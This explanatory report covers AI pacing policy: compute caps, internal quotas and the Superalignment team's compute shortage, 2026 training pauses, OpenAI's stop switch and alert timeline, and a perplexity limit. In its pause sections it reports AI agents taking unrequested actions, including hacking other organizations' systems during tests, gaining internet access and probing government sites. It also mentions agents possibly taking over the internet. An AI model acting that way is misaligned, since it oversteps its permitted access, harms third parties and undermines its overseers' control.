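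The second gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla study, which found that developers following earlier advice were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. The other methods they included contributed a combined factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain, including the Transformer's, to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of that total and Chinchilla for 16%. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold.

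The apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore be largely one old invention becoming more valuable as training runs grow. In an example from the study, a series of ever-larger modern Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing from year to year when compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size.

A ceiling on training runs would stop that kind of growth even if researchers were otherwise unrestricted. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the effect with higher figures from an earlier version of the study. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but it would have risen only 155-fold in runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and nearly all of the remaining gain would have come from the Transformer. Forethought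 concludes that better methods would erode a ceiling more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold progress a year implies.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a limit on scale would also make new methods harder to find, because their benefits might be too small to notice in small experiments. Chinchilla fits that argument. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, suggests that the mistake it corrected lasted until 2022 partly because it mattered little before models became very large, and partly because finding it took a series of massive training runs. The Transformer fits less well, since its inventors needed only eight old chips and its advantage over LSTMs was already clear in small models.

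### How far the scaling result can stretch

The experiments behind the 3,360-fold estimate took three days on eight V100s, which are much slower than H100s, so the experiments would easily have complied with Barnett's hardware cap. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the measured lines by about five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the slopes therefore change the total gain greatly. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the gain is 485-fold, and if it is 25% larger, the gain is 35,860-fold, even with the lines fixed to the observed results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. In every variation the team tried, the Transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of the gain, but the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

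Better training data may also explain fast progress, but the experiments didn't test it. Epoch AI thinks data explains recent gains better than scale does, because capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. The benefit of better data could itself depend on scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor text helps small training runs but eventually harms large ones.

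Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought points to two other studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute. If those estimates are right, an even larger share of progress depends on scale.

### How progress can stall under a ceiling

The usual formula for effective compute, E = S × T, multiplies software efficiency S by training compute T, so capability keeps rising as methods improve even under a ceiling on T. In an appendix, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme alternative in which methods need scale to pay off. In the same symbols, it is

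**E = min(S, T) × T**

where min(S, T) means the smaller of the two. Suppose a ceiling holds T at 10, in arbitrary units. As S rises from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100. When S reaches 20, capability is still 100, and further improvements in methods add nothing until the ceiling rises.

If the government then raises the ceiling to 20, capability jumps to 400. Doubling the compute quadruples capability because developers can also start using methods that had gone unused, so relaxing a ceiling could be riskier than one would expect from the increase in compute alone.

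Real methods probably fall between the two equations. The estimate that a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower uses the simple product S × T, so it may be too low if methods work well only at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why progress might not stall. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting limit, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as many university labs already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If research shifted this way, past progress at small scale would understate what researchers could achieve under a cap.

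Some evidence suggests that training a model to a fixed, modest level of ability has become much cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that cost $73 and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The post attributes about sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold works out to about 1.9-fold a year. The post's guess is that better data contributed more to this than better algorithms did.

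MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster rate for recent models. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from later phases of training. This seems inconsistent with slow progress at small scale. However, a small model can learn from the output of a larger one, and its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Some of the savings might therefore disappear under a cap that applied to everyone.

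### What would reconcile the two results

Considering experiments and training runs separately resolves part of the conflict. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP on each research project would have allowed the Transformer but blocked Chinchilla. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it would have allowed at least 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. A cap on experiments therefore looks even weaker when innovations are weighted by their value than it does in Barnett's count, provided that someone had recognized the Transformer's potential and could train it at full size.

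Applying the same cap to training runs would have been far more restrictive. Developers could have used only a thirteenth of the typical 2023 budget, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would have been about 2.7 times smaller and would have stopped growing. So Barnett could be right that caps still allow many discoveries, while Gundlach and colleagues are right that developers need scale to benefit from them.

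This calculation depends mostly on one innovation, and the next important one may be more like Chinchilla. A better test would measure how much compute each method in Barnett's catalog saves at several scales, using much larger runs than Gundlach and colleagues were able to do. Barnett also suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute their failed experiments used. With both sets of figures, analysts could estimate the share of progress a cap would have blocked, rather than the share of innovations.

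Historical data can't show how researchers would adapt to a cap. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. Testing the teams' discoveries in both small and large runs would help show whether scarce compute leads to methods that work well within a cap, or mostly to ideas that fail at full scale.

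## Quotas and rate limits inside companies, and OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI companies already give their research teams different amounts of compute. Managers set the budgets, and software called a scheduler applies them by choosing which jobs run on which chips. A team whose jobs keep waiting in the queue works more slowly, even if nobody has told it to stop. According to its former co-leader, this happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI smarter than people.

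### How a scheduler divides the chips

A cluster is a large group of connected chips, usually shared by several teams. Amazon's cloud business sells software for dividing one up. AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* explains how an administrator can give each team a quota and let teams borrow whatever the others leave idle. A typical scheduler works like this:

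1. An administrator assigns each team a number of chips. The team's jobs start immediately as long as they fit within that number.
2. If a team leaves some of its chips idle, the scheduler lends them to teams with jobs waiting.
3. Every job has a priority. When there are too few chips for all the waiting jobs, those with the highest priority start first.
4. If a team wants its chips back, or a more important job arrives, the scheduler stops a running job to make room. Engineers call this preemption. The stopped job returns to the queue and later resumes from the last point at which it saved its progress.

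How well a quota protects a team depends on whose jobs can preempt its own. Under a strict guarantee, a team can always reclaim its chips, and only jobs running on borrowed chips risk interruption. But a company may also let its most important jobs take chips from any team, with good reason. The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so if a few break down, thousands of others may sit idle until replacements arrive.

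Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and its safety team has a quota of 200, or 20%. If the company's main training run has top priority and takes those 200 chips for 12 hours a day, the safety team averages 100 chips, or 10% of the cluster.

The team also loses work at each interruption. If its jobs save their progress every four hours, each daily interruption destroys two hours of work on average, and restarting might take another hour. That leaves nine useful hours a day, equivalent to 75 chips running all day, or 7.5% of the cluster instead of the 20% the team was nominally given. An experiment that should take a week takes almost 19 days.

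In effect, the team has 2.7 times less compute than its quota implies. If e is 0.6 for safety research, the value used in the slowdown model for research in general, the team's research effort falls by a factor of about 1.8. Nobody seems to have measured e for safety research, and it may be lower for work that needs few chips.

Borrowing compute could make up some of the loss, but there may be little to borrow. An unnamed commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that research teams at top companies get their compute budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep nearly all their chips busy. This is weak evidence, though it fits the industry's shortage of chips.

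### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how often a person or program can send requests to a model. A common way to enforce it is the token-bucket method. Each user has an imaginary bucket of permits, called tokens, and each request uses one up. (AI companies also use "token" to mean a piece of text.) The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. If it is empty, new requests fail or have to wait.

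With a bucket of size B and a refill rate of r, the most requests a user can make in a time t is

maximum requests = B + r × t

Suppose the bucket holds 100 permits and refills at one per second, and an AI agent sends five requests per second. The bucket loses four permits a second, so it empties after 25 seconds and 125 requests. From then on, the agent can make only one request per second. Over the first hour it makes 3,700 requests instead of 18,000, so it works about 4.9 times more slowly.

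The limit has no effect on an agent that needs only 100 requests, because the bucket covers them all. A bucket ten times larger would allow longer bursts but raise the hourly total only to 4,600, while doubling the refill rate would raise it to 7,300. For long jobs, the refill rate matters much more than bucket size.

A limit on request rate would barely slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Users can also get around it. Ten agents with separate limits can make ten times as many requests as one, so restricting their total work requires a shared limit. An agent can also put more work into each request, which is why AI companies often limit the amount of text as well.

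Anthropic uses the token-bucket method for developers who connect their own software to its models. For subscribers, it limits total use over a period. In August 2025 it added weekly limits to the existing ones, which reset every five hours, because some subscribers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. On the $200-a-month plan, most could expect 24 to 40 hours a week with Opus 4, then its most powerful model. A single agent working nonstop would use that up in less than two days.

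Limits on customers can slow outside researchers who depend on a company's models, but they don't slow the company itself and may even help its research by freeing up chips. To slow the company, a rate limit would have to cover its internal agents and be paired with a quota on computing power for experiments and training runs.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To support this, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

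Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the promised compute in the fourth.

The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and about 17 times as many two years later. If 103,000 is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, the promised compute would have been worth these shares of its total:

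| Reading of the pledge | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The true shares could have been higher, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, OpenAI could have fully kept its promise while using only about 1% of its compute on the problem by 2025.

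Delivering most of the promised compute in the fourth year would also have helped safety less than delivering it earlier. In Gan's economic model, a company that diverts compute from customers to safety research should generally do so early, because what it learns reduces later risks.

OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some work outside the Superalignment team toward the 20%. But counting its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe would have required a loose reading of the promise, because OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to those efforts.

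### How the team ran short

The team never got close to 20%, according to the half-dozen people Kahn interviewed. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more mid-quarter could request "flex" compute. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total compute was far below the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

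The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", that the research was getting harder to do, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported Leike's closing message, which urged OpenAI's remaining employees to change its culture. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

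Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account would mean that the team's compute depended heavily on one executive's standing, while the second would mean that OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

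Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. Kahn's account of their reply includes nothing about the 20%.

OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the argument for this move but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers might get chips more easily in a larger team, but a merged budget makes it harder to tell how much compute safety work receives.

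Leike's account is the strongest evidence of a shortage because it is first-hand and on the record, but it contains no figures. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The public doesn't know which experiments the team proposed, so it can't judge whether managers turned down valuable or wasteful ones. Even if managers had a plausible reason for each refusal, the refusals together could have slowed the team a great deal.

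The team would also have struggled to do this work elsewhere. OpenAI argues that independent researchers often can't do alignment research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute.

OpenAI was more explicit when it later canceled Sora, its video generator. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said the company was so short of compute that it had to focus, and that other work mattered more. The Superalignment team, by contrast, ran short of compute even though OpenAI had not withdrawn its public promise to support it.

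A limit on a company's total research compute could have the same effect if managers cut safety research first to protect compute for the next model. This is one reason the AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research.

### What companies have disclosed since

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI used about 12%.

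The 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured. Epoch AI's spending estimates imply that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that was still true in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6% of Anthropic's total.

Anthropic also cautioned that the share is a poor measure of overall effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A single week may also be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run started or finished during it. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they could monitor such figures.

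OpenAI has been less specific. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" for its Astra model, but gave no number. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored, but the resemblance to its 2023 pledge is a coincidence. The estimate covers checks on models as they work, not research into controlling future ones, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would use 2% of the total.

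Even an accurate figure for a safety team's share of compute wouldn't show whether the team was short of chips. The team might use 6% because it needs no more, or because managers refused its requests for 20%. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to see the refused requests and interrupted jobs as well as the compute the team used.

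## Training pauses and waiting periods at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training in 2026 after their AI agents took actions that nobody had asked for, such as breaking into other organizations' computers during tests. Most of their other research continued. Anthropic later postponed a large training run by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait would gain more time if it applied to every new model.

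| Step | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
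| Anthropic, summer | The riskier reinforcement learning tasks and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks | Other training |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Other research |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. These tasks often involve software tools, which give the model more opportunity to cause problems than it has when learning to predict text.

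OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). The company used the time to strengthen the isolated environments where its models work and to extend its monitoring.

In response to the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each type of job before letting it resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as were many jobs involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure environments. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

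TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began or when normal work would resume. The company mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much training time it lost. It is also unclear what happened to the chips that the paused jobs would have used. OpenAI had other uses for chips. In September, demand for Astra was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

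The second pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from September 20 to October 1 and explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. An article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that the pause also covered research use of the models with tools, while ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned, so that model was probably delayed by more than eleven days.

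OpenAI announced this pause without an end date. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in the future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A pause with a condition for ending can last as long as the problem does, but OpenAI both chose the condition and judged whether it was met.

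A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal condition, that companies have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that standard as something to work toward, because new abilities are hard to predict.

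### A switch that stops research jobs

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and it also stops if the system itself fails.

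The switch takes only 35 seconds, but someone first has to notice the problem and decide to use it, which can take much longer. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The whole response could therefore take about 48 minutes.

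A switch like this would make it easier for a company to obey a legal order to pause, but a regulator would still need to see which jobs were running to confirm that the company had obeyed.

### What Anthropic paused

The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had already paused some of its work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

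Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments with unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. An environment is a collection of tasks with the software needed to attempt them. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly paused its own. By the time of the announcement, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

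Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave some pretraining researchers similar duties. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. These moves could slow research even without a limit on chips, because fewer people would be designing experiments and training runs. But Axios does not report how many researchers moved, and most of the engineers came from product teams whose work may have had little effect on the next model.

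### From the pacing letter to Amodei's essays

In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies took the word "pacing" from the letter to describe what they were doing. It was milder than "pausing", and Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both using it while neither was stopping.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of misbehaving agents like those in the summer's worst incident could be able to take over the entire internet.

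The essay argues that a pause might help now, though it would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so researchers had little to study. Today's models show such behavior. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

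Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of cooperation between companies were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also open to coordination. Siddiqui reported that he had talked to staff about arranging a voluntary pause with other companies, although agreement might be hard to reach.

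President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay's publication, saying America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei had already conceded that a verifiable limit covering both countries might not be achievable. Later in September, Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

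Trump's objection applies most strongly to a long slowdown by the US alone, which could let Chinese companies catch up, and less to a wait of a few weeks. The White House was also more receptive to outside evaluators, and Amodei later wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turned the general idea into proposals for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. States would remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with that part but doubted Anthropic's wider strategy of competing at the frontier while setting a good example for other companies. Mowshowitz thinks this encourages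 everyone to race while the example is still "woefully inadequate".

The essay also announced the postponed training run and the 14-day wait. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

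### How a waiting period slows research

If Anthropic finishes training a model on March 1, its 14-day promise means it can't use that model until March 15 for research aimed at making future models more capable. Until then, its coding and research agents keep running on the previous model. Anthropic can keep using all its chips, and the promise as worded allows it to test the new model or use it for safety research.

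During the wait, the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old model the company does what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays its research by 2.3 days. Holding back a model that didn't help with research at all would cause no delay.

These small losses add up over successive models. If better AI is the only thing making research faster, and the wait is short compared with the time AI takes to improve, the total is roughly

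**delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(F)**

where ln is the natural logarithm and F is how many times faster research has become since the wait took effect. If research becomes twice as fast, the total delay is about 0.7 times the length of the wait. It reaches one full wait when research is 2.7 times as fast, and two when it is 7.4 times as fast. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research and more as the contribution grows.

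*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project's more detailed simulation. The table shows the median delays for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
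|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic promised | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The results roughly fit the formula. The delay is close to one waiting period at the first milestone and a little under two at the second. This increase shows that a wait keeps adding delay after AI has taken over the research, because that is when AI speeds up the research most.

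These medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes and assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is taking over research. For the 60- to 90-day version, Lifland assumes a start in January 2027 and a separate wait for every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into several small ones. It could also use a model for research before officially finishing its training. Evaluators with access to the company's internal records might notice either tactic, but the law would need to define what counts as a new model and when training ends.

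Lifland thinks the 14-day promise is useful partly as practice, but recommends longer waits. Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency substantially extend its waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and California's bill SB 27 also includes a waiting period. The AI Futures Project has compared such waits with caps on research compute and supports both.

### Why postponing one run does so little

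The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, even though it sounds like a bigger step than waiting 14 days to use a model. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is that research continues in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, six more weeks of research make them about 13% more efficient. If the compute available for training grows fivefold a year, the company can also use about 20% more of it. Together, these gains give the delayed model about 37% more effective compute than it would have had on the original date. The company would normally have gained the same amount in six weeks, so the delayed model can be as capable as the trend predicts for its new date.

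Anthropic still has to do six weeks of research without the new model's help. If that makes research 6% slower, the company loses about two and a half days over the 42 days, in line with the estimate. The real simulation is more complicated, and a company that had already fixed the design of its training run would gain less from the extra research. But its researchers could also improve existing models through reinforcement learning or use the idle chips for experiments.

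Anthropic postponed one run, whereas the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait applies to one model after another. If Anthropic postponed every pretraining run by six weeks, those delays would presumably add up too, but their effect would still depend on how much progress came from pretraining and how much from work that continued in the meantime.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could still delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic could lose customers or its lead over a rival, even if the rival's next model arrives on schedule and AI as a whole advances almost as quickly. A company acting alone can therefore lose a lot while causing very little delay. This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but not a reason to expect much from one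 company's postponement.

OpenAI's pauses probably delayed its progress somewhat more per day, because they stopped reinforcement learning and evaluations as well as postponing a future training run. Even so, a two-week pause can hardly delay progress by much more than two weeks unless the company also has to discard work.

### Are the steps far too small?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour. After the first essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, though he believed the only safe choice was to stop. The 14-day promise looked to him more like slowing to 85.

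Häggström supports this with a calculation. Suppose six more generations of Anthropic's models separate today's from one that nobody can control. If each generation waits 14 days and nothing at all advances during the waits, the total delay is

6 × 14 = 84 days

Häggström means this to be generous, and Lifland's estimates suggest that it is. In those estimates, the same promise causes a delay of about 28 days by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The two calculations have different end points, but much of the difference comes from Häggström's assumption that progress stops during each wait. In practice, older models would keep helping with research.

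Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay that, whatever its rivals do. This position is known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and critics and supporters debated it at length in November.

Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose the technology's benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not do so.

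The central disagreement is over how long it takes to make AI safe. If a few months of careful work are enough to make the next models safe, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days could help considerably. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. On that view, the US needs many years, far longer than its lead over China, so it needs an international agreement.

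Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the US would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks the US needs a deal because he worries about China catching up. Trump has the same worry but concludes that the US should keep going.

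Based on the estimated delays, neither of Anthropic's voluntary steps is likely to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his first essay. Even the proposed law, with its initial wait of 60 to 90 days, would provide less than half a year. These estimates don't establish how much time is needed for safety.

### Limiting perplexity

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* named pacing as one of the company's policy aims and promised concrete proposals. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on how good a model may become at predicting text, regardless of how much compute the developer used.

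The measure is perplexity. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions.

For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 90%, 50%, 25% and 60% to the next four correct tokens. Its log-perplexity is about 0.67. Its perplexity is e^0.67, or just under 2, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

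*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know which ones. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and stay within it until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

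OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to start the process, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Tenobrus of METR calls the measure "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Unlike a ceiling on FLOP, a perplexity limit would stop efficiency gains from producing a better pretrained model.

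Comparing companies would be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If the −ln(p) values for a word add up to 1.4, the average per token is 1.4 when the word is one token and 0.7 when it is two, even though the model predicts the word equally well. A per-token limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring uncertainty per character on the same text would avoid this problem.

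*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an independent organization could create a shared set of text for such comparisons, but identifies cheating as a bigger concern. A capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some tokens zero probability. Auditors would easily notice that, but a company might find subtler tricks, such as training on unusual data that worsens the score without making the model much less useful. Auditors would have to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

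Some changes would be hard to classify even if everyone were honest. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, but the model's perplexity might then no longer be comparable with that of other models.

The limit would also leave reinforcement learning and other later phases of training unrestricted, as Pachocki acknowledges. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then probably build still more capable AI without crossing the perplexity limit.

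Two of Pachocki's other concerns are about where to set the perplexity limit. A model's perplexity score doesn't show whether it can do something specific and dangerous, such as hack a bank. Also, no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues don't consider these serious obstacles because they think there is already enough reason to slow down.

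An overhang is harder to avoid, because research into better pretraining methods could continue. If these methods become three times as efficient each year, companies will have methods about 1.7 times as efficient to use when a six-month limit ends. A company could also break the agreement and advance quickly.

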